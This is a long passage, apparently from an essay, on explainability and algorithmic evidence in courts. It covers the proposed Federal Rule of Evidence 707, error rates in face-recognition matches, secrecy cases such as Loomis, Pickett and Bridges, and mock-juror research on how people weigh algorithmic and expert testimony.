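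The list predicts new criminal charges, not new crimes. If police patrol one area more heavily, its residents will collect more charges for the same behaviour. Garrett and Rudin stress that criminal-justice records are full of errors and gaps; in 2021, about 40 per cent of US law enforcement agencies sent no crime data to the FBI. They treat this as a reason to insist on glass-box models. They are right about mistakes in a defendant's own file, since a readable rule shows which entries to check. But the defendant cannot tell from the rule whether the records used to choose it were sound.

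### Images, speech and text

Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text. The claim that simple models do just as well is therefore weakest for facial recognition, one of the tools that worry them most, because it works on images.

Their answer is to build networks that are partly readable. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, and shows which parts it matched, such as the bird's head with a sparrow's head. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. They improve on post-hoc explanation because the comparisons are part of the calculation itself. But a judge still could not recompute the result or say why the network rated two heads as similar. Large language models lack even this partial readability,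 since no rule list or points table can do what they do.

Rudin's weaker proposal is the more practical one for an overseer. Under the strict rule, the parties could dispute what "equally well" means, and a company could defend a black box by pointing to an AUC advantage of 0.01. If companies had to report both figures, the court or regulator could see how much less accurate a readable model would be and decide whether the difference is acceptable.

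### Criminal and civil courts

How open a model must be may depend on the kind of case. Porębski, in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary* (2024), considers three levels of openness: readable models, black boxes with post-hoc explanations, and black boxes with no explanation. He would keep unexplained black boxes out of every court, because parties are entitled to reasons that a higher court can review. In criminal cases he would allow only readable models, because the state is acting against an individual who may go to prison, and protecting that person's rights matters more than speed. Civil cases are usually about money, and efficiency matters more in them, so he would also accept black boxes with post-hoc explanations there.

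Porębski also argues that an approximate explanation leaves doubt about the prediction, and that criminal courts must resolve doubt in the accused's favour. This argument is less convincing, because that principle mainly concerns guilt, whereas courts mostly use risk scores for bail, sentencing and parole. Dividing cases by branch of law is also imprecise, since a family can lose its home in a civil case, while a criminal case may end in a small fine. A rule based on what the person stands to lose would be better, although harder to write into a statute.

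### What the citizens' juries chose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, that considered whether AI systems should provide explanations even if this made them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. They heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. For each of four scenarios, they chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than a human expert, a partly explained one that was as accurate as an expert, and an unexplained one that was more accurate.

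| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health scenarios, jurors wanted to save lives and avoid wasting kidneys, and many thought patients had little need to know how the system reached its answer. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help offenders change and let people challenge biased decisions. The recruitment result is less certain, because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the partly explained system while the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems.

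The choice of witnesses may have influenced the contrast. The health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems, not people subject to them. A later survey experiment, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, also found that people put accuracy first.

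Both studies presented the trade-off as a fact. The survey told participants that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, and the organisers of the juries made up the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are sometimes just as accurate, so nobody has to choose. Evidence from Florida and Kentucky suggests that predicting reoffending is close to being such a case. The 21 jurors in the criminal justice scenario gave up a full explanation for extra accuracy, but a real court might have been able to get that accuracy with almost no loss of explanation.

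## Expert explanation and validation tests in court

Nobody can recompute a facial-recognition match by hand, so a court must rely on witnesses and tests to assess it. Suppose a camera films a robbery in a US city. A police technician runs a still from the footage through a face-search program, which compares it with a million stored photographs and returns a man's name. The police arrest him, and at his trial the prosecution wants to tell the jury about the match.

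The judge first has to rule on whether the evidence is *admissible*, meaning that the court may consider it. If so, the jury decides how much weight to give it. The same steps apply in civil cases, where an insurer might offer a computer model of a storm as evidence.

### What a judge asks of an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not:

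- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert's opinion applies them reliably to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to check the method behind an expert's opinion. It suggested that they consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, whether other specialists have reviewed it in print, whether they generally accept it, and whether any standards control its use. Some state courts still use the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on whether the relevant specialists accept the method.

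In the robbery case, a suitable expert would know how often the program matches the wrong person and what kind of photographs the testers used. The expert would also have to show that those tests apply to this still image, because a program that works well on passport photographs may do badly on a blurred picture taken from above.

Before trial, the defence can ask for the prosecution expert's opinions and the reasons for them, and can hire its own expert. Its lawyers may get to question the prosecution's expert twice, first at a hearing without the jury and then in front of the jury. The defence would want the test reports, the settings, the original still and the program's full list of candidates. The code is harder to get, because developers often call it a trade secret. If the judge admits the match, jurors hear the expert, the cross-examination and any defence expert. Judges usually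 tell jurors not to accept an opinion merely because it comes from an expert.

Judges already apply Rule 702 and similar state rules to experts who rely on AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, collected examples. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, a damages expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. He could not remember what he had typed, what sources Copilot had used or how it worked. The court tried Copilot, found that the same prompt gave a different figure each time, and did not trust the expert's calculations.

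The prompts an expert gives an AI model can be as revealing as code. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. An expert witness used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M, and the prompts show how the report was produced. An opponent who has the prompts can ask the expert which conclusions came before the analysis.

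### A witness who only pressed the button

The prosecution might instead call only the technician, who can say that the program returned the defendant's name but doesn't know how well it works. Rule 702 governs expert opinions, and the technician doesn't give one, so the match may have to satisfy only Rule 901(b)(9), which concerns authenticity. That rule requires only enough evidence for the judge to decide that a reasonable jury could find that the process produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) even allows a written certificate to replace the witness. The jury could therefore hear about the same match after a much weaker check, and the defence would have nobody to cross-examine about the program's errors.

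*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows that a party may need little evidence that a device works. Gafford was on trial for delaying and embezzling mail. A woman called Karen had put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her own home and tracked it to Gafford's house. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had first tried it on something she posted to her brother, which arrived. The appeal court held that this was enough. Her test amounted to a validation study with one case. One successful test may be enough for a familiar tracking device, but a technician could just as easily vouch for a face search on the basis that it had worked once before.

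Some judges require more proof under the same rules. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case, the government offered spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted phone network. The defence argued that European police had probably used AI to prepare the spreadsheets. The government had only a vague certificate about where they came from, and the judge refused to admit them without further proof of accuracy. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, welcomed the caution but thought it risky to rely on authenticity rules, which are not really about reliability.

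Stricter rules of evidence for trials would also come too late for some people, because police do not need admissible evidence to make an arrest. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued after St. Louis police arrested and jailed him largely because of a wrong face match. He claimed that the officers had no training in the software and that the photographs came mostly from people of colour with traffic tickets. The judge let the claim over training go ahead.

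### The unfinished Rule 707

In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 to close the gap, and the judiciary released the draft for public comment that August. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met that rule's four requirements. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

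The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected to the wording. Christina Cambo, a Florida defence lawyer, asked at a hearing in January whether an MRI scan or a heart trace would count as machine-generated (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2026). She also said a radiologist could avoid the rule by relying on an AI diagnosis and presenting the conclusion as a personal opinion, because Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on material that the court has not admitted.

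Mark Abramowitz, who represents injured consumers, worried about the exemption. Drug companies may soon use AI to answer and log complaints by phone. If the system records a caller's chest pain as heartburn, the company's files will suggest that it had no warning of a heart problem. The company could claim the exemption by calling the system a simple instrument, much like an answering machine. Today plaintiffs can question the person who sorted the calls, but with AI the safety director might only be able to say that the system recorded the call that way. When Capra pressed him, Abramowitz accepted that lawyers could deal with this under the existing rules by questioning whoever chose the system's settings, but he doubted that judges would allow the time.

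Other critics disliked the borrowed standard. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objects that the rule would make judges decide whether training data is reliable. In written testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness wanted standards written for machines, so that nobody had to adapt language meant for human experts. Capra answered that much AI evidence will come with an expert, so a separate standard would put the same system through two different tests. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the draft would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several commenters feared that parties would read it as permission to present AI evidence without an expert.

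The Justice Department, which would often offer such evidence, preferred no rule. Its representative told the committee in May 2026 that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand experts. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were seeing such evidence now.

Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who was on the witness list for the January hearing, also spoke in May. She and Owens both used the example of Cellebrite, software that police use to copy data from phones. A program that goes beyond copying a suspect's messages and identifies the suspect's key contacts is doing an analyst's job. Roth pointed out that a judge could currently admit the program's conclusion through a lay witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny, which she called untenable. This fits her earlier argument in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*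 that the rules give litigants too few ways to challenge information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose.

At that meeting the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) settled on a preferred redraft. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires notice to the other side. Admissibility "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert" who explains how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof. Roth understood "provide" to mean that an expert's written statement might sometimes be enough.

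The expert may satisfy the judge without ever appearing before the jury. The committee considered a version that also required an expert at trial, but members preferred the more flexible text. In its explanatory note, the committee suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group of civil defence lawyers, asks whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. An instruction is a weak substitute because jurors learn from it that errors happen, but not how often.

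The committee decided not to publish the redraft yet. It planned a conference with technical experts and litigators for its autumn meeting, which PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* lists for 15 October 2026 in Boston. That meeting could not put a rule into force, because a redraft still needs another round of comment and several further approvals. For now, the technician can still testify without an expert. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

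### Treating the output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap in another way, by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what was said. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. A police officer therefore can't normally testify that a neighbour named the defendant as the robber. But the rule covers only statements by people, and no rule directly stops the officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant.

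In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, the insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, AI and radar data. The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay, according to internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* (2025).

The rules committee considers hearsay a poor fit for AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the hearsay rule helps judges decide which of a dead witness's statements to admit, even though the witness can't be cross-examined. Bellin's proposal also has the advantage of excluding AI output by default, so the party offering it has to find a reason to admit it.

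Admissibility would then depend mostly on the exceptions to the hearsay rule. One exception admits hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and a judge applying it to a face match would presumably ask about error rates, much as under Rule 702. Another admits records that a business routinely keeps, which could let in much automated output with little scrutiny. The drug company's complaint log is not hearsay, even under Bellin's definition, if the company offers it only to show what it had been told, and not that the callers really had heartburn.

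### Explaining the mechanism or testing the results

A judge applying Rule 702, Rule 707 or an expanded hearsay rule would still have to decide what counts as proof that an AI system is reliable. Some commenters on Rule 707 wanted an expert in every case. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, and that an expert-only rule might soon look outdated.

The redraft gives experts a role, but they need not know why the program picked a particular face. Its note says that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by showing "through an expert" how the developers trained the system, and by proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. In December 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) described the same concession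 without the words "through an expert", so the committee has added that requirement since.

Cambo argued for more because, she said, *Daubert* assumes a human expert who can explain a method, whereas the developers of large language models can't explain how outputs arise or how often they are wrong. She is largely right that developers can't explain how outputs arise, but her claim about error rates is too sweeping. Anyone with enough cases whose answers are known can measure how often a system gets a particular task wrong.

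A better argument for looking inside a model is that a test can miss a fault when the test data has the same flaw as the training data. The text classifier that relied on the word "Posting" did well in testing because the test messages came from the same discussion groups as its training data. Examining the words it used revealed the problem. A test on messages from a different source would probably have revealed it too, but only if someone had thought to run one.

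A method can still be unsound even if an expert can explain how it works. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a damages expert used two software tools to value patents. He could not explain how the first calculated its scores, and the judge rejected it. He understood the second, but the judge rejected that too because the expert had given its inputs, including the number of inventors, equal weight without any reason to think they reflected a patent's value.

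Courts also rely on sources that can't explain how they reach their results. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug-detection dog's record in training or certification could justify trusting its alert. The Court did not require the handler to explain how the dog's sense of smell works. The case concerned grounds for a search, which have to meet a lower standard than proof at trial.

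For admissibility, good tests should count for more than an account of the mechanism, provided they test the system for the use at hand. In its note, the committee tells judges to consider whether the training data suit the population in the case, whether testers worked in similar conditions, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent can get access to it. The best reason for having an expert is to answer follow-up questions about these points, which a report can't do. The expert needs to know the tests in detail but need not claim to know how the network reached its output.

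### What an error rate shows about one face match

Suppose independent testers have found that the program in the robbery case wrongly matches 1 person in 100,000. The police ran the search on a million people, so about 10 innocent people will match. If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, there will be about 11 matches in all, and a given match will be right about 1 time in 11. The prosecutor would therefore be wrong to tell the jury that there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the defendant is the wrong man.

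In general, over many searches, the share of matches that are right is about

c ÷ (c + N × f),

where c is the chance that the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, N is the number of other people searched, and f is the rate of false matches. The table applies this to a few searches with the same program.

| People searched | Chance that the search finds the culprit | Innocent people matched, on average | Share of matches that are right |
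|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Certain | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 10 | 1 in 21 |
| 100,000 | Certain | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | Certain | 0.1 | 10 in 11 |

The program is equally accurate in every row. A judge could work out how strong the match is as evidence from three numbers, without knowing how the program works. One of those numbers is the size of the database, and no knowledge of the program's inner workings can replace it. The match is still useful to detectives, who can look into 11 people much more easily than a million. It also becomes far stronger evidence if something separate, such as fingerprints on the till, points to one of the 11.

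The defence should ask whether the program reported every match or only the best one. A jury that hears only one name will not know that about ten others may have passed the same threshold. The best-scoring candidate may well be more likely than the rest to be the culprit, but only a test of how often the top candidate is the right one can show how much more likely.

An average error rate can also obscure differences between groups. Suppose 200,000 people in the database belong to a minority group for whom the false-match rate is 1 in 25,000, while for the other 800,000 it is 1 in 400,000. The search will produce about eight false matches from the minority and two from everybody else. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000, but a member of the minority is 16 times as likely as anyone else to be falsely matched.

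Rates this low take a lot of testing to establish. By a common rule of thumb, testers who make n independent comparisons between different people and see no false match can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 comparisons without a false match. They should also use pictures like the one in the case, since a rate measured on clear portraits is weak evidence of the rate for a blurred still.

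### When the developer keeps the system secret

Opponents can check such figures only if somebody gives them access, and courts have responded to secrecy in different ways. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge considered a score from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The company would not disclose how COMPAS weighted its inputs, so neither Loomis nor the state's Supreme Court could learn how it had reached his score. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score must not decide a sentence. It also ordered that reports containing a score carry warnings for judges about the secrecy, possible bias against minorities and the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin.

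Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that her colleagues had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet had refused to let its developer file a brief. The warnings the court required with COMPAS scores are accurate but of little use to a sentencing judge, because they don't indicate whether a particular defendant's score is likely to be too high or too low. A court-ordered validation study in Wisconsin would have produced error rates without revealing the formula.

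Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and tried to dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its algorithm and code secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, so a teacher could lose a job because of an unnoticed error in the data or code. The court let their due-process claim go to trial. It didn't order the company to reveal anything, reasoning that the proper remedy would be to stop the district's policy without exposing the trade secret. The district later settled, agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

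In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors in a murder case to give the defence access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The prosecutors had argued that published validation studies already showed the program to be reliable. The defence replied that only the source code would show whether it did what its makers described. Without independent examination of the code, the court could not know whether programming errors affected the results. The code and related documents were to be disclosed under a protective order, which kept them from competitors.

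*Pickett* shows a limit of validation studies. A study covers only the DNA mixtures chosen for it, so it can miss a coding mistake that affects only an unusual kind of sample. TrueAllele follows rules that programmers wrote, so an expert can look for such mistakes by comparing the code with the method it is supposed to carry out. A neural network's code, however, may be faultless while the errors lie in millions of learned numbers. For the face search, access to a working copy of the program would therefore help the defence more than access to its code, because an expert could run thousands of test pictures through it.

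Two European courts considered whole schemes rather than one person's case. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many public bodies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, because fraudsters might adapt to them. It told the District Court of The Hague that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this or rule out discrimination against poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 they held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. As in Houston, the model stayed secret and the authorities could no longer use it.

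In *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The manufacturer treated its training data as confidential, and the court could not learn whether the software was biased by race or sex. The police offered figures on the people the software had flagged, but the court found these insufficient because the system had deleted everyone else's data, so nobody knew the make-up of the crowd. For instance, eight false alerts for women would be a rate of 0.8% if 1,000 women had walked past, but 0.008% if 100,000 had.

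The court accepted that the manufacturer might have good commercial reasons for confidentiality, but held that these did not excuse the police. Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider equality, and the police had not done enough to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The court declared their use of it unlawful on this and other grounds, including the wide discretion officers had over whom to look for and where. It did not order disclosure or a permanent ban. A police force could meet the equality part of the ruling with a properly designed test, without seeing the training data.

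### The British presumption that computers work

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, a law-reform body, which thought it served no useful purpose. Criminal courts fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

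In the Post Office scandal, an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls at local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them of offences such as theft and false accounting. To challenge the figures, the defendants needed evidence of faults in Horizon. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records, and the Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, failed to disclose what it knew. The trial courts therefore could not learn that Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls.

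In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Neither step abolished the presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming it from January to April 2025, but the presumption continues to apply until legislation or a higher court replaces it.

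Going back to the old rule would not be enough for AI. A certificate that a computer was working properly can help with Horizon-type faults, where the machine departs from what its designers intended, but the face-search program can match ten innocent people while working exactly as intended.

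## How jurors, judges and lawyers weigh algorithmic evidence

After a court admits a face match or a risk score, someone still has to decide how much to rely on it. Researchers study this by giving invented cases to lawyers, police officers or mock jurors (members of the public eligible for jury service). Economists and statisticians have also followed real judges whose courts began supplying risk scores. An explanation could affect how far people shift their judgment towards the evidence (its weight), how well they understand it, or only how confident they feel about it, which is the easiest of the three to measure but the least useful to a court.

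### A bullet match before mock jurors

In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) tested how mock jurors respond when an algorithm backs up a human expert. Participants read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only evidence against the defendant was a comparison of a bullet from the scene with a gun found in a car. Depending on the version they read, a firearms examiner concluded that the bullet came from the gun, that it did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive.

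Some participants also read about an algorithm that compares 3D scans of the scratches on two bullets and gives a score from 0 to 1. The score always supported the examiner (for example, 0.989 for a match), and one of the algorithm's developers explained how it worked and what its limits were. Some participants also saw photographs and charts. The case had 12 versions, one for each combination of three possible conclusions, with or without the algorithm, and with or without pictures. The analysis covers the 569 people who passed both attention checks.

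The examiner's conclusion had by far the largest effect on verdicts. When the examiner found a match, 62 per cent of participants voted to convict, compared with 7 per cent when the result was inconclusive and 5 per cent when the examiner found that the bullets did not match. Adding the algorithm had little effect on how likely participants thought Cole was to be guilty. Rogers and Vanderplas had worried that people would mistake a score of 0.989 for a 98.9 per cent chance of guilt, but they found no sign of this. Many participants also saw that a matching gun does not prove who fired it. On average, those who acquitted Cole despite a match put the chance that the gun was involved at 76 per cent and the chance that Cole was involved at 60 per cent.

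The ratings of the testimony are much less informative. Across all 12 versions, 89 per cent of participants chose one of the top two points on a seven-point scale for the reliability of the examiner's comparison. That left almost no room for an algorithm to raise the ratings, so the experiment can't show whether jurors trust an expert more with an algorithm's support. Rogers and Vanderplas call this *scale compression* and suspect that the testimony gave people too little reason for doubt. They suggest adding tougher cross-examination about error rates and wrongful convictions. Some participants may also have lost track of which side each witness was testifying for, which would have weakened even a good cross-examination.

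Of the 259 people who read about the algorithm, a random forest, 38 per cent said they understood everything about the examiner's method, but only 25 per cent said so about the algorithm. Nobody tested whether they had understood either one. The lower figure could be a good sign if people were more honest with themselves about how well they understood the algorithm than about how well they understood the examiner's method.

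### What jurors do with error rates

A court that admits an AI system because of its validation studies relies on jurors to use the results. Older experiments on evidence from human forensic experts give some reason to doubt that they will. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) examined whether the examiner's background, the sophistication of the technology, or scientific testing of the method affected how jurors viewed forensic evidence. The examiner's background and experience had a strong and consistent effect. Scientific testing had some effect among online participants, but none in a realistic simulation with actual jurors or jury-eligible adults.

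Jurors can also overlook how large a number is. Rogers and Vanderplas recount a 2018 experiment by Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich on software that expresses the strength of a fingerprint match. An examiner might testify that the similarities were 10 times more likely if the same person left both prints, or 100,000 times more likely. Mock jurors gave about the same probability that the defendant had left the prints in either case.

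Stating match rates as frequencies may help with this. In a 2001 study by Koehler, which Rogers and Vanderplas also recount, people learned what proportion of the population would match a DNA sample and had to work out how many matches to expect among 500,000 people. They got it right 61 per cent of the time when the figure was a frequency (such as 1 in 1,000) and 42 per cent when it was a probability (0.1 per cent). The probability also made them more inclined to believe that the suspect was the source. Jurors in the face-search case need to do the same calculation to see that about ten innocent people will match. The expert should probably give them the answer, since about four in ten people got it wrong even with the frequency.

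### Satisfying explanations

Lawyers choose experts partly for how well they explain things. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments on this with a total of 1,853 mock jurors. The case concerned a murdered student, and the expert testified that DNA on her car door matched the defendant, a highway patrol officer. The case did not involve AI, but the expert had to explain a technical method to people who could not check it.

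In all three experiments, people who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to vote guilty. Each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a guilty vote in the first experiment, and about 1.5 and 1.4 times the odds in the other two. The expert's education and gender had no consistent effect on verdicts.

This does not show that satisfaction caused the verdicts, because participants rated the explanation after giving their verdict, and those who had just voted guilty may have thought better of the testimony that supported them. The third experiment addressed this problem by giving some of its 738 participants a worse explanation, in which the expert gave the same conclusion and grounds but was hesitant and casual and often said "like". Average satisfaction fell from 6.06 to 5.67, and people thought the expert knew less, but the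 change in verdicts was too small to distinguish from chance.

Gittings and colleagues did find an indirect effect. The clearer version made the expert seem more knowledgeable, and people who thought the expert knowledgeable voted guilty more often. But the link between seeming knowledgeable and guilty votes is again only a correlation. They expect that a bigger contrast between the explanations would have changed verdicts, which is plausible because even the worse one scored 5.67 out of 7. The experiment does show that delivery alone changes how expert a witness seems. A fluent witness for an AI company could benefit from this whether or not the system works.

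### A short film and a judge's instructions

Jurors might assess testimony better if they were taught to recognise poor testimony. In *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023), 641 adults watched a 45-minute mock trial. For most of them, the trial included an expert on prints left at a crime scene. In the good version, the expert followed the US Justice Department's guidelines on what such witnesses may claim. In the bad version, the expert broke three of those guidelines.

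Some participants first watched a film of about four and a half minutes. According to FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison*, the film's narrator describes how examiners compare prints and which statements are appropriate in court. Participants who saw the film rated the bad expert about half a standard deviation less credible than the good one, a moderate difference, while those who hadn't seen it rated the two experts about the same.

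In an earlier test, reported in *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*, people who saw the video gave lower ratings to five improper statements, but the video might have made them suspicious of experts in general. LaBat and colleagues could rule out that explanation because they also included good testimony.

Special instructions given after the trial had no effect, so the instruction on machine-produced evidence that the US rules committee suggests may not help either. The film may have worked better because it came before the testimony and described specific faults to listen for, though LaBat and colleagues did not test which of these mattered. A film about face searches could tell jurors to listen for the size of the database and whether anyone had tested the program on blurred pictures.

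Participants could tell that an expert was overstating the case, but even the film did not change their verdicts or their ratings of the print evidence itself. Springer, of the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, describes a similar pattern in research on wording, where guilty verdicts stayed about the same however strongly the expert expressed a match. Jurors seem to accept the expert's claim of a match and ignore the qualifications. If they treat AI evidence the same way, an explanation of its limits will have less effect than its author hopes, and the judge's decision to admit the evidence will matter more.

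### Blaming the machine

Jurors in a civil trial may have to divide the fault for harm that an AI system helped to cause. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors two cases each from a set of four, including one in which an AI system deleted a company's data and another in which a scammer used AI to fake a kidnapping. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company deploying it and the AI system. Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks on both cases, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case.

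US law does not allow fault to be assigned to an AI system, because it is not a legal person and cannot pay. The researchers explained this rule, removed the AI system from the form and asked participants to divide the fault again. One participant had first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system, and then changed this to 25 for the victim, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would now get $75,000. If the participant had instead moved the AI system's entire share to the deployer, the victim would have got $90,000.

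In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI system, at least part of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this shift is harmless arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling up the rest raises everyone's share. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, the figure fell to 27 per cent. The law has not settled whether a deployer should answer for its system as an employer answers for an employee, so it is unclear whether the shift is a mistake. The result still matters to judges, because correctly instructing jurors that the AI system cannot legally be at fault may cost the victim money. A judge could reduce that risk by also telling jurors how the law treats a company's responsibility for its software.

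### Lawyers and police officers who doubt algorithms

Unlike jurors, who see algorithmic evidence once, police officers and lawyers may work with it every week. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in these fields for *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*. They compared respondents' *stated trust* in a source with their *behavioural trust*, meaning their reliance on its advice. The respondents took part in three experiments, each of which randomly varied the source of the advice.

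| Task | Human sources of advice | How much people followed the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast whether a defendant will commit another felony | An experienced judge, or a survey of 286 people | Slightly more than the judge, and clearly more than the survey |
| Decide whether to issue a search warrant after an identification | An anonymous informant, or an eyewitness | More than the informant, and about as much as the eyewitness |
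| Choose a prison sentence | A judge, a prosecutor or a probation officer | About as much as the judge, and less than the other two |

In the first experiment, respondents read a short profile of a real defendant from Broward County and gave a forecast. They then saw the advice and could revise it. The weight of the advice is

(final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advice − first forecast).

Someone who first estimates 40 per cent, is advised 60 per cent and moves to 45 per cent has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Most respondents trusted themselves above anyone else, and 79 per cent gave the advice a weight below 0.5. They gave the algorithm's figures about 6 per cent more weight than the same figures from the judge.

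Some respondents' actions did not match their stated views. One did not trust the algorithm because "I have no idea what it's calculating", but followed it slightly more than people followed the other sources. Another wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. A third called algorithms good but ignored the advice completely. In the warrant experiment, a respondent who thought the data could be racially biased was still likely to issue the warrant.

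After the first experiment, comments on the algorithm were slightly more positive on average than those on the judge or the survey, although respondents were more negative than positive when asked about algorithms in sentencing and bail generally. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that the professions distrust algorithms but obey them anyway. The comments do show that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour, so a court that asks a police officer "Do you rely on this software?" should not put much faith in the answer, even if it is honest.

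Kennedy and colleagues measured how far respondents moved towards the algorithm's advice, not how accurate their final forecasts were, so the experiments also did not test whether following the advice was a mistake. Respondents learned that the algorithm was based on thousands of past records, but not how often it was wrong or why it gave a particular figure. In the warrant case, they learned that the program's confidence was 75 per cent, but not how many faces it had searched. Only about 3 per cent of respondents had been judges, so the results mainly concern lawyers, paralegals and police.

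### An explanation that left out race

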